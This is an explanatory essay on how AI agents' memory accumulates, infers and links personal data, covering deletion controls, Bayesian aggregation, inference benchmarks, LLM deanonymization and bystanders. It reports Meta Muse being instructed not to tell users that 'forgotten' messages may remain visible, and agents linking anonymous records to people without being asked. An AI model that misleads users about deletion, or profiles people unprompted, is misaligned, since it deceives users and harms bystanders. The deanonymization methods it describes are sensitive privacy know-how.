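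OpenAI also measured an improvement between its 2025 and 2026 memory systems, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. So merging and rewriting appear to make a profile more accurate as well as more complete, although the newer system still failed about a quarter of the test on accuracy over time.

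Supporters can add that plain-text files are better than a hidden profile. David Singleton of Meta wrote that the company wants users to see the files Muse writes while it works out how to serve them better, and users can ask for a copy. Few people have been able to read what an advertising network has inferred about them. But TIME doubts that most Muse users know the files exist, and files kept in several separate stores could be just as readable.

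This evidence does not show that an agent needs to keep everything it remembers in one store. The photography answer required only a list of equipment. In another OpenAI demonstration, ChatGPT plans a few free days in Singapore for a user who likes wildlife photography, needs strong air conditioning to sleep and dislikes cramped seating when dining alone. Those details could all be kept in a separate store for travel. Planning Muse's dinner party requires knowing what the guests can eat, but not what disputes they have had. OpenAI's figures compare one memory system with its predecessor, so they show that better memory helps, but not how much would be lost if information about health, work and family were stored separately.

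A stronger argument for pooling is that nobody can predict which facts will matter together. If the agent that orders Teresa's groceries also has a record of her medicines, it might flag a food she should avoid while taking them. An agent that keeps grocery and medical information separate could miss this, and the loss might be serious. Often, however, a narrower fact is enough. An agent arranging meetings needs the fact that Teresa is busy every third Thursday, but not the reason. Where the reason matters, the agent could ask her before combining it with her schedule. OpenAI already offers a limited form of separation in project-only memory, which keeps a project's chats from drawing on chats outside it.

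More memory can also make an agent worse. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling his research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. The instruction stayed in its memory file, and for months the tool filtered out preprints he would have wanted, without showing an error message. He also describes a November 2026 report by Anthropic in which two models played the video game *Pokémon Red*. One kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine and won four. The models differed in more than their number of files, so the result is only suggestive, but it counts against the assumption that an agent with more notes will do better.

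### What users can see, change and delete

OpenAI told customers at the launch that a Dot learns more about its user the longer they work together. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that each Dot works across the apps its user chooses to connect, and that users give it goals and define what it can do. Custom Rules let users set preferences for how it acts. Such a rule could stop a Dot from sending an email about Teresa's treatment but still leave information about it in the Dot's memory.

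People create Dots through ChatGPT, and OpenAI documents ChatGPT's memory controls in more detail. The help page for those controls does not mention Dots, so it is unclear how far they apply to Dots.

ChatGPT users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers about them, or ask it what it remembers. A list under an answer may also show which chats, files or emails contributed to it. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor, and that the summary can omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". So if Teresa finds no mention of an illness in her summary, she can't conclude that ChatGPT has no record of one.

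The controls for removing information each reach only part of what ChatGPT holds.

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the fact less often | The original source |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it to personalize answers | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | The chat goes | Any saved memory that came from it |
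| Deletes the summary and turns memory off | The remembered information in the summary goes | Past chats |
| Turns off the use of chat history | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and saved memories |
| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT loses future access to it | Past chats that used the app's content |

OpenAI advises users who want to remove a fact completely to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared it, and every other source in which it appears. That is realistic for a fact they typed once, but harder for one that an agent read on a screen, because they may not know which task exposed it. The user may also need the source. Teresa can't remove her hospital appointments from her calendar, and the agent may write the same memory entry again the next time it opens the calendar. Similarly, OpenAI says that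 if a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may form new memories from the old chats that remain.

Derived facts are even harder to delete. Suppose Teresa deletes Tuesday's chat and asks the agent to forget the tablets. Saturday's entry, "in chemotherapy until March", mentions neither the drug nor the pharmacy, so a search for the deleted fact would not find it. The entry remains after part of its evidence is gone, and it becomes harder to challenge because nobody can check that it rested on a guess about tablets. A system could avoid this by recording which observations support each entry and reviewing the entry when one of them is deleted. But the recorded evidence would be another copy of what Teresa wanted to delete, and even an instruction never to bring up her chemotherapy would have to contain the word.

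Muse's instructions also make it less candid with users about deletion. Meta told TIME that each person stays in control and can always tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. TIME found that such a request does not necessarily erase the message in which the user shared the information, and that Muse is instructed not to mention that the original messages "may remain visible in the chat". Meta could reasonably treat the chat as the user's own record, separate from what Muse has learned. OpenAI's products make the same separation, but OpenAI's help page tells users to delete both. A Muse user who hears only that the agent has forgotten something has little reason to go back and delete the message.

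## How scattered observations reveal facts nobody stated

The entry "in chemotherapy until March" drew on a calendar, a pharmacy page, a chat and a spreadsheet, none of which mentioned an illness. An agent can infer an attribute like this in two ways. It can add up weak evidence, where each observation makes a conclusion somewhat more likely. It can also combine records that mean little alone, such as a flight number on a ticket and an airline's public timetable, which together show when somebody lands.

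Teresa's week is an example of adding up. It would become an example of joining if the agent later opened the hospital's floor plan to look for parking and found the cancer centre's day unit on level 3. Her calendar note reads "day unit, level 3", so the floor plan, a public page that doesn't mention her, would make the guess nearly certain. If the plan showed the rheumatology clinic there instead, the guess would no longer be plausible.

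### Adding up weak evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far weak evidence can go. In its odds form, the rule starts from the odds that a person has some condition $C$ before anyone looks at the evidence, then multiplies them by one number for each observation $E_i$:

$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1,E_2,E_3)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E_1,E_2,E_3)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}\times L_1\times L_2\times L_3,\qquad L_i=\frac{P(E_i\mid C)}{P(E_i\mid \text{not } C)}$$

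Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 2% chance means odds of 2 to 98. The likelihood ratio, $L_i$, is how many times more common an observation is among people with the condition than among people without it.

Suppose 2% of an agent's users have the condition, and the agent makes the three observations below about one user. All figures are fictional.

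| Observation | People with the condition | People without it | Likelihood ratio | Probability from this observation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular visits to a day unit | 60% | 10% | 6 | 11% |
| Somebody else collects the children on set days | 50% | 10% | 5 | 9% |
| Anti-nausea tablets | 40% | 5% | 8 | 14% |

Each observation alone leaves the condition unlikely, but together they multiply the odds by 6 × 5 × 8 = 240, which gives odds of about 4.9 to 1, or a probability of 83%. If the agent makes the observations in the order of the table, the probability rises from 2% to 11%, then 38%, then 83%. The tablets produce the last and largest increase, although on their own they would have raised the probability to only 14%.

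At these rates, 2,000 of every 100,000 users have the condition. All three observations hold for 240 of them and for 49 of the 98,000 users without it. An agent that recorded the condition whenever it saw all three would be right about 240 people and wrong about 49, and it would miss the other 1,760 who have it.

The multiplication is valid only if the observations are independent among people with the condition and also among people without it. Within each group, learning about the tablets must not make the hospital visits any more or less likely.

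The observations about Teresa violate this assumption. Any parent who spends every third Thursday in hospital needs somebody to collect the children, whatever the treatment is, so the childcare adds little evidence once the agent knows about the visits. If its likelihood ratio drops from 5 to 1.5, the combined probability falls from 83% to about 60%. In the extreme case, the observations are copies of each other. An agent that stored the hospital visits in three notes and counted each note as new evidence would multiply the odds by 6 three times and arrive at 82%, when the single observation justified 11%. A memory system that saves its own retrieved notes again could make this mistake.

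Correlation can also strengthen a conclusion. If the other treatments that day units offer rarely cause nausea, very few people without the condition would have both the visits and the tablets, so the pair would count for more than 6 × 8.

The calculation should also include evidence against the condition, which an agent can easily miss because it consists of things that are absent. If Teresa's calendar contained no appointment with a cancer specialist, and that absence had a likelihood ratio of 0.2, the probability would drop from 83% to just under 50%. The formula gives the confidence the evidence justifies, but a language model may not do this arithmetic, and its stated confidence may be well above or below that level.

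The 17% of entries that are wrong also cause harm. Each of the 49 people in the example would have an illness on file that they don't have, and the agent might turn down their meetings or tell a relative about the illness. They could hardly object, since they wouldn't know about the entry. Many of them would have some other illness, because healthy people seldom visit a day unit and take anti-nausea tablets, so a mistaken entry could still expose that something is wrong with their health. The entry would probably state the illness as a fact, as Teresa's did, without the figure of 83%.

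### From forum comments to phone screens

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) began the study of whether language models can infer personal facts from what people write. Earlier privacy research on these models had mostly examined whether they repeat personal data from their training. The researchers gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, location, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. The researchers had set the correct answers by reading the same comments, with the help of forum names and search engines that the models did not have. The scores therefore measure agreement with careful human readers, who could have been wrong about the writers.

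Some of these inferences need only one clue, because a single remark with a very high likelihood ratio can provide as much evidence as many weak ones. In one of the study's examples, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

The researchers also ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that removed places, names, ages and dates. GPT-4 still identified the location about 55% of the time, down from 86%. Removing these details made less difference when the answer had to be inferred. Across all the attributes the researchers could test, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points where the comments had given the answer most directly, but by only 8 where a human reader had found it hardest to work out.

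People write forum comments themselves, but much of what an agent reads on a screen comes from other people, companies and the device. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong et al., September 2026) measured what vision-language models can learn from phone screens. The researchers invented 50 people and gave each a profile of 25 attributes, such as phone number, income level, mental health and shopping preferences. An agent then carried out routine tasks, such as ordering a meal or adding a contact, in 16 Android apps, and the researchers planted facts from the profiles in its screenshots. They entered the facts in the apps themselves where they could, and for about a third of the items they had an image generator repaint part of the screen.

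This produced 320 samples with 2,960 planted items. An average sample had about 11 screenshots and between seven and ten of the person's attributes. Some items were explicit, such as an email address, while others were indirect, such as an app icon, a playlist or the contents of a shopping cart.

The researchers showed each model the screenshots in order, asked it to list the private information on each one, and then asked it to fill in the person's profile. GPT-5-mini did best, recovering 71% of the attributes when it could revise the profile over several rounds. The table gives the results for a single prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

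| Model | All attributes | Attributes shown outright | Attributes needing inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 40% | 59% | 26% |
| Gemma3-27B | 48% | 62% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5VL-72B | 56% | 82% | 37% |
| GLM-4.5V | 60% | 76% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70% | 83% | 59% |

The strongest model scored more than twice as high as the weakest on attributes that needed inference, but less than 50% higher on attributes shown outright. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so the best current models would probably infer more. Scores also varied widely by type of attribute. GPT-5-mini recovered about 90% of names, phone numbers and similar identifiers, but most models recovered fewer than half of the behaviour and preference attributes. Success rates on health attributes ranged from 73% to 90% when the screen gave a clear cue and from 20% to 54% when it did not.

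All of these scores come from models told to build a profile. An agent ordering a meal has no such instruction, so the 71% is a better measure of what a provider or an intruder could extract from the stored screenshots than of what an agent would write down unasked. GPT-5-mini recovered 42% when asked to describe the user without a list of attributes to fill in. That is probably closer to what an ordinary memory summary might contain, although even this prompt asked about the user.

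### Whether profiles grow with exposure

Cen and colleagues had each model build the profile five times from the same screenshots, with its earlier answers still in its input. The score of the smallest model, Qwen2.5VL-7B, rose from 34% to 52%, and GPT-5-mini's rose by 8 percentage points. The researchers present these gains as evidence of a compounding risk.

The screenshots contained no new evidence after the first round, so this result shows that a model misses things on a first reading and finds some of them later. It does not show facts adding up over time. The result is still relevant to stored screenshots, because a provider can have a model reread them, or have a better model read them next year.

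A smaller experiment tested aggregation across apps more directly. It combined tasks from different apps as if one person had done them all, and each model updated a single profile after every task. Every model inferred more attributes as the number of apps grew, and the larger models approached their limit sooner. The researchers describe this pattern but give no scores, so it is evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size.

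When a person's habits change, one new task can be enough to bring much of their profile up to date. The team gave each of the 50 invented people four tasks in sequence and changed about three habits or preferences between one task and the next. GPT-5-mini recovered 71% of the current attributes overall and 68% of the changed ones. It started each task with an empty input, so it had no older profile to correct. The test therefore doesn't show whether an agent with a memory would replace the old value or keep both.

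All these results come from synthetic data, which makes them easier to score but harder to apply to real people. The researchers sampled a few core attributes for each person and had a language model fill in the rest to be consistent, for example by matching income to occupation. Real people are less consistent. A nurse may have inherited money, and a man's phone may be full of his daughter's games. A model that relies on stereotypes would therefore do better on the invented people than on real ones. Guessing would also score some points, since gender has only two values in the data and income level only four.

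Some checks support the benchmark. GPT-5-mini did almost equally well on repainted and unaltered items, and it reached 72% on a set of unmodified screenshots with natural cues and 65% on iPhone screenshots. The researchers removed failed taps and unexpected pop-ups from the recordings, so an agent in real use might see more private information than the benchmark includes.

### What people notice

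Cen and colleagues also showed screenshot sequences to 16 people. For each of two fictional users, participants read about the user, watched an agent work through the user's apps, and rated on a five-point scale how much each type of personal information was at risk. One sequence had private items masked where the task did not need them, which lowered the average rating.

Thirteen of the 16 participants rated the overall risk of the unmasked screenshots as high, but participants were less good at telling which facts were exposed. The models had correctly inferred 32% of the attributes that participants rated as safe or uncertain. The mismatch was greatest for interests and occupation, which a model can piece together from several screens even if no single screen states them.

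This evidence comes from only sixteen people watching two invented users, and they were instructed in the questionnaire to look for leaks. In everyday use, someone like Teresa would be checking whether the agent had ordered the right tablets. She might think to close a page that shows her date of birth, but she would have little reason to hide a parking receipt. If people generally overlook indirect clues, asking users to approve what an agent may see mainly protects facts that are directly visible.

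### Traits inferred from real people's adverts

*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026) tested aggregation on real people using adverts, a part of the screen that most users ignore. The data covered 435,314 Facebook adverts seen between 2021 and 2023 by 891 Australians, who had installed a browser plug-in for a research project and answered a questionnaire about themselves. The adverts were grouped into browsing sessions of between 3 and 50 adverts, with no gap longer than about six and a half minutes. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advert, guessed the person's traits from each session and noted its reasons, then made a final guess from all the notes on that person.

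The difference between one session and the full history shows how much accumulation contributes. The last column of the table gives the score, over all users, from always choosing the most common answer in this sample.

| Trait | One session | Full history | Most common answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 59% | 75% | 64% |
| Age, in seven brackets | 20% | 41% | 21% |
| Party preference, from five options | 35% | 40% | 37% |
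| Income, in twelve brackets | 10% | 9% | 16% |

As sessions accumulated, the model's accuracy on age doubled, and with the full history its guess was on average less than one age bracket from the truth. Accuracy on gender also clearly improved. Shuffling the order of the sessions lowered accuracy on these two traits by only three to five percentage points, so most of the gain came from the amount of evidence.

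The result for party preference is much weaker than it appears in the study's summary. Chen and colleagues report that the model far outperformed a baseline that always gives the most common answer in national statistics. But that baseline scored 3% on party, which matches the share of volunteers who supported the Liberal–National Coalition. Labor supporters made up 37% of the sample, so always answering "Labor" would have done nearly as well as the model, which scored 40%. The model was not given these shares, so its score reflects some real information, but it was wrong about three people in five.

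For income, a longer history did not improve accuracy, although the wrong guesses were slightly closer to the true figure. Bayes' rule predicts this when the likelihood ratios are near 1, because even a thousand observations will not separate rich people from poor people if each observation is about equally common in both groups.

Baiyu Chen, the study's lead author, notes in UNSW's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026) that advertising systems choose what to show partly from profiles they have already inferred. The adverts a user sees are therefore far from independent evidence. If Facebook has wrongly inferred that a user is retired, a hundred adverts for cruises and hearing aids all reflect that one mistake, and a model that treats them as a hundred separate clues will assign a very high probability to the user being retired.

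The volunteers were self-selected Facebook users on desktop computers, and more than three quarters had a university degree, so the figures may not apply to other people or sites. Newer models may also do better than Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a sample of 100 sessions, GPT-5 identified gender 76% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 74% for six human judges, though it was no better at identifying party preference. The study's main warning is about browser extensions that secretly collect adverts, but a screen-reading agent already has the adverts in its screenshots.

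### Joining records that complete one another

Joined records can reveal a fact even when none of them is evidence for it alone, whereas each observation in the earlier examples, except the floor plan, carried a little evidence. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session, the user mentions the code of the programme they booked it for. Later, the user comes across a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the three records establish that the user will attend counselling at that clinic on that date.

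The paper calls this cross-session inference, meaning a sensitive conclusion that requires records from more than one session. In Bayesian terms, the code alone has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for counselling, since people also book driving lessons and dental check-ups with codes. The directory entry also has a ratio of 1, because it is the same for everyone. If the two records were treated as independent, their ratios would multiply to about 1, which is no evidence of counselling. But once the agent has the directory, the same code is nearly conclusive.

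The two mechanisms also respond differently to a missing record. In the fictional medical example, removing any one of the three observations still leaves a probability of between 38% and 49%. Without the directory entry, however, the remaining records don't reveal the counselling programme at all. Joining therefore fails more easily than adding up, but leaves much less doubt when it succeeds.

The researchers built MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 invented cases that each spread a sensitive fact about a person over four or five sessions. The fact has three parts: a service or attribute, a place and a date. In one case, scattered records reveal that the user is repaying overdue rent through a neighbourhood centre, and the later task is only to write to a letting office about a changed payment date. The researchers accepted a case only if none of three language models could find the connection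 in any single session, at least two found the whole fact in the complete history, and none found it after one of the links was broken.

The team then tested six memory systems. Each processed the sessions in order, selected what to store, and retrieved up to five records for the later task. That task never required the sensitive fact. Another model, the reader, wrote the answer. The team ran each case three times and counted it as a disclosure only if at least two of the answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

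| What the reader received | Cases disclosed from retrieved records | Cases disclosed from the whole store | Retrieved inputs containing service, place and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 5.9% | 6.6% | 60% |
| MemoryBank | 8.7% | 13.9% | 98% |
| Mem0 | 9.4% | 14.6% | 65% |
| SimpleMem | 9.4% | 17.7% | 82% |
| MemGPT | 11.1% | 14.2% | 100% |
| A-Mem | 13.9% | 14.9% | 100% |
| Full history, no memory system | 22.9% | – | 100% |
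| No history | 0% | – | 0% |

The zero in the last row rules out lucky guesses and clues in the task itself. All six memory systems disclosed less than the full history did, but this is only partly reassuring. LangMem had the lowest rate, and in 40% of its trials some of the necessary facts never reached the reader. Losing facts reduces disclosure in this test, but it also makes a memory system less useful. Every memory system also caused disclosures in some cases where the full history had not, from 1 case for LangMem to 15 for A-Mem. Selecting and rewriting records can bring two clues closer together than they were in the original conversations.

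A-Mem and MemGPT delivered all three facts every time but still disclosed less than the full history did, so the presence of the facts does not fully explain disclosure. Yang and colleagues suspected that links between records also mattered. To remove those links, they took names and reference codes that appeared in several records and replaced them with a different label in each place. In the 207 cases where the service, place and date all remained visible, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem, from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT, and from 25.6% to 8.7% when the reader had the original messages as separate items.

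This is the most informative result in the paper because it separates the facts from the connections between them. A privacy check that looked for sensitive words would have found all of them before and after the change, even though the risk differed greatly. But the connections also helped with legitimate work. Without them, the reader gave less helpful answers and refused more requests.

The main figures all come from one small reader, Qwen3.5-9B, which was told not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need. It was not very capable and completed at most a fifth of the cases to the benchmark's standard with any of the memory systems. Other readers, with 3 to 31 billion parameters, had disclosure rates between 0.7% and 20.1%, with no simple relation to size. None of these was a frontier model. Stronger models may state fewer private facts outright, but they can still reveal them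 indirectly. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that three recent models of this kind almost never named a user's sensitive attribute under a privacy instruction, but a reader of their messages could still infer it in 16% to 25% of cases.

MemJoin's rates also measure only what the agent stated. An answer that revealed the counselling programme but left out the date did not count, and neither did a conclusion that the model reached but did not state. The rates therefore probably underestimate how often an agent can make the connection.

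### Why a check on each new record misses the risk

A developer might try to prevent this with a filter that checks each record before the agent saves it and rejects the sensitive ones. The filter would block a note that Teresa has cancer, but it would let through the appointment date, the programme code and the directory entry. None of these is sensitive when it arrives, and the records or tasks that would make them sensitive may not exist yet. If the directory entry arrives last, the record that reveals her cancer is a line from a public web page with no personal information in it.

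Making the filter stricter does not solve the problem. In the fictional medical example, if the filter rejected every mention of regular day-unit visits, the agent could no longer manage hospital appointments for 11,000 of the 100,000 users, and 9,800 of those 11,000 do not have the condition. A filter that rejected only records pointing to an illness with a probability above 50% would let all three observations through, because the highest probability for any one of them is 14%.

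Comparing each new record with everything already in the store would catch more, including some cases like the directory entry. But a store of 1,000 notes contains about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Shared names and codes would considerably narrow the search for records that can be linked. They would help less when several observations together suggest a fact, because a record of anti-nausea tablets and a record of a falling salary have no code in common.

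Even a perfect comparison would cover only what is in the store, and the fact that completes the inference can come from elsewhere. The hospital's floor plan may never enter Teresa's memory file, but it could be on the screen during a later task, when the model's input also includes the calendar note that the filter approved months earlier. Or the model could have learned in training what the hospital treats on level 3.

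## Identifying people and profiling those who never used the agent

Teresa's agent can always link the hospital visits it has recorded to her, because it works inside her accounts. But much of what it reads about other people comes without a full name, such as a "K." in a calendar, a face in a shared photo or a forum post under a pseudonym. The agent, or anyone else with access to its memory, can add such a record to someone's profile only after linking it to a specific person, which often takes only a few ordinary facts.

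### Identification as a count of bits

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits a group in half. Singling out one of about 8.2 billion people takes about 33 bits, because halving 8.2 billion 33 times leaves roughly one person. The digital rights group EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation) gives a formula for the number of bits that a single fact contributes:

$$\Delta S = -\log_2 \Pr(X = x)$$

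Here $\Pr(X = x)$ is the share of people for whom the fact is true, so rare facts contribute more than common ones.

| Fact | Share of people | Bits | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a particular town of 20,000 | 1 in 410,000 | 18.6 | 20,000 |
| Birthday, without the year | 1 in 365 | 8.5 | 55 |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 1 | 27 |

These facts add up to about 28 bits, and singling out one of the remaining 27 people takes less than 5 more. Knowing the person's employer can be enough. If one in a hundred residents works at the town's furniture factory, that fact adds 6.6 bits, and there is about a three-in-four chance that nobody else in town fits all four facts.

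Bits of identifying information can simply be added only if the facts are independent, and the same condition applies to multiplying likelihood ratios. EFF's example is a star sign, which gives 3.6 bits on its own but none to someone who already knows the person's birthday.

The bit count also depends on the size of the starting group. Cook (2017), in *Quantifying the information content of personal data*, calculates that living in a region of 20,000 people gives only 14 bits about someone already known to be American. An agent often starts from a far smaller group. If the "K." in Teresa's calendar is one of her 250 contacts, 8 bits are enough to identify K., and a birthday alone would do so about half the time.

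*33 bits nonsense* (2011), from the think tank ITIF, accepts the basic idea of this argument but attacks the conclusions that privacy advocates drew from it. The bit count shows only that one person fits a description, not who that person is. Naming that person requires a second record that contains the same facts and the name.

### Matching people by what they write

Researchers first demonstrated such matches with structured data. Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, full birth date and sex were enough to identify 87% of Americans, a figure based on the 1990 census, according to Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov took film ratings that Netflix had released without names and matched them to public profiles on the film website IMDb, using a handful of films per person. Pseudonymous forum accounts mostly escaped these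 attacks, because programs could not easily compare free text and a human investigator might need hours for each account.

Language models have removed much of that protection. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested a method with four stages. First, a model extracts facts that may identify the writer, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby. A search then finds the accounts with the most similar summaries. Next, a model compares these candidates and picks the best match, or none. The last stage gives each match a confidence score, so that the researchers can discard doubtful ones.

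The researchers ran the method on three datasets. In the first, they linked profiles on LinkedIn, a professional network, to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. In the other two, they split individual Reddit users' activity in half and tried to match the halves.

| What the method had to match | People to match | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision | Older method |
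|---|---|---|---|---|
| A LinkedIn profile and a Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 45% | 0.1% |
| Film reviews in a general forum and in smaller ones | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Comments from before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third | Near 0% |

Recall is the share of people the method matches correctly, counting only those who have a match among the candidates. Precision is the share of its guesses that are right. Accepting more mistakes raises recall. The best result was 68% recall at 90% precision, while the best older method had almost no recall at that precision. For 1,000 people with a match, that means 680 correct matches, about 76 wrong ones and 244 people for whom the method makes no guess. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to about 55% with all 89,000, a small loss for a pool 89 times as large.

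The film test shows that more text makes people easier to identify. Its summaries contained only film reviews, and at 90% precision the method found 3% of the people who had discussed one film in both halves, but 48% of those who had discussed ten or more.

The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the older method was built for tables of ratings and the researchers had to adapt it to text. The older method still does well on its original task. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reran the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 users. Given eight slightly altered ratings per person, the older method identified 98% of them and GPT-5 identified 99%. Given only two, the older method identified between 56% and 60%, GPT-5 79% and Claude 4.5 53%. Language models therefore add little when the data is plentiful and already in tables, but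 far more when it is prose, as most of an inbox is.

Recall may also be lower outside the tests. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their own accounts, so they probably took less care than people who want to stay hidden. In the Reddit tests, both halves came from the same account, whereas somebody who keeps two accounts apart may write differently in each.

Every person in the main tests also had a match among the candidates, which a real search cannot assume. Lermen and colleagues show how precision depends on $\pi$, the share of people who have a match:

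$$\text{Precision}(\pi) = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + \pi W + (1-\pi)F}$$

$R$ is recall, $W$ is how often the method picks the wrong candidate for someone who has a match, and $F$ is how often it picks a candidate for someone who has none. Suppose an agent tries to work out which of Teresa's contacts wrote the posts in a local forum, with $R$ at 80% and both error rates at 5%. If half the writers are her contacts, 89% of its guesses are right. If only one writer in a hundred is a contact, 14% are right, and most of its guesses attribute strangers' posts to her contacts. A method can avoid this by guessing less often. With a match for only one person in 10,000, a version of the researchers' method had 90% precision, but its recall was about 9%.

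### When an agent sees both accounts

An agent in Teresa's browser doesn't need any of these stages, because it can read both her username and her real name on her screen. If she writes in a patients' forum as "heron71", that name appears at the top of the forum page, and her real name appears in her inbox. A memory entry such as "posts as heron71" would attach everything she has written in the forum to her real name.

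Leaving out that entry would only partly help. Even if the agent keeps its notes on the forum posts separate from its notes on her email, anyone who obtained both sets could compare them, much as Lermen and colleagues compared LinkedIn with Hacker News. The notes would also be easier to match than the original posts, because a model would already have extracted the useful facts.

Agents sometimes make such links without being asked. Ko and colleagues built 60 pairs of small invented tables. Each pair had one anonymous table and one identified table, and exactly one person appeared in both. In one case, the user asked only whether customers who write reviews also spend more. On harmless requests like this, Claude 4.5 picked out the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of data, and GPT-5 did so in 0% to 25%.

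Each table had only ten records and the tasks required comparing the two, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would identify people in an ordinary inbox. They do suggest that an agent can identify people as a by-product of trying to be thorough. A privacy instruction cut Claude's average identification rate from 77% to 7%, while its task-completion score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. But when the user asked it to find a named target, the same instruction cut that score from 0.99 to 0.45.

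### How bystanders enter someone else's agent

Karin has no agent, but Teresa's agent can learn about her from what she shared only with her sister or her family. It reads Karin's messages when it opens the sisters' chat to ask about Thursday. The family's shared calendar might contain "Karin: job centre, 10:00". A spreadsheet for their mother's care, which the sisters edit together, might list what Karin can pay each month. Teresa's photos show Karin's children, often with the date and place stored in the file.

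Such information can reach memory without a request to save it. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents' memory, includes emails and documents that users paste in for an immediate task among the risks it examines. A user who wants help answering Karin's email may not think of pasting it in as giving the agent facts about Karin.

There is still little research on bystanders. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that come to involve people besides their main user. Of the 123 roles it recorded for these other people, only 8 were for people who appeared solely through a user's messages, files or other data. Most of the rest were for people who used the assistant themselves or communicated with someone through it. The consent tools that researchers had built mainly limited what cameras and microphones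 capture, so they would not protect Karin's messages.

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) had 465 Americans install an app on their phones that sent their contacts, calendar entries, current location and ten photos to language models. The models looked for sensitive facts and showed each participant five conclusions. About 10% of the conclusions concerned a family member or relationship, 2% concerned a child, and 24% referred to "you or someone close to you". These groups overlap because one conclusion can concern several people.

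Small details were sometimes enough to infer something about a person. A calendar entry with someone's name and the word "ultrasound" suggested a pregnancy. The researchers also kept the organisation field of each contact, because people use it to note how they know somebody, for example by entering the name of a dating app.

Participants rated 49% of the conclusions as accurate and another 17% as somewhat accurate. These ratings are weaker evidence for conclusions about bystanders, because they came from the phone's owner rather than the friend or relative, and because a statement about "you or someone close to you" is true of many people. The models were also instructed to look for sensitive facts. But they saw only ten photos and no messages, whereas an agent like Teresa's reads whole conversations.

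### Why the user's consent does not cover them

Teresa can agree to let a provider process information about herself, but she can't agree on Karin's behalf. Researchers call this problem interdependent privacy, meaning that one person's decisions affect the privacy of others. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) notes that this includes people who don't use the service.

The permission Teresa gives also has limits. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) gives the example of a shared calendar, which a user may allow an agent to read without allowing it to infer another participant's emotional state or store that person's private information. Reading Karin's latest message to answer it is close to what she would expect. Adding "out of work, husband unaware" to a permanent file is a new use of the message, and Teresa's permission to open the chat doesn't mean Karin would accept it.

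Asking every bystander for consent is impractical. An inbox can contain messages from thousands of people, and most of them could not judge a request without knowing what the agent might later infer. They may also be unable to refuse. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent may expose non-users' private data*, reports that people who don't use Muse have no way to opt out of it. Data protection law exempts purely household activities and separately imposes duties to inform third parties, but neither provision lets a user consent on a bystander's behalf.

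### Many agents, one person

Suppose four people who know Karin use agents.

| Whose agent | What it has read about Karin |
|---|---|
| Teresa's | She has lost her job and has not told her husband |
| A friend's | She is viewing a one-bedroom flat on Friday |
| A former colleague's | She is disputing her redundancy pay |
| Her husband's | The couple must renew their mortgage in January |

Together, the four records suggest that Karin is planning to leave her husband, though the flat could be for her mother. None of the four users has enough information to guess this, and Karin has no list of the agents that hold information about her.

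The parts stay separate unless somebody gains access to more than one store and has a reason to combine them. They would also have to check that the records refer to the same Karin, but her phone number or email address would make that easy. If all four people use the same product, its provider may be able to combine the records. An intruder could too, as could the agents themselves if they exchange information about her.

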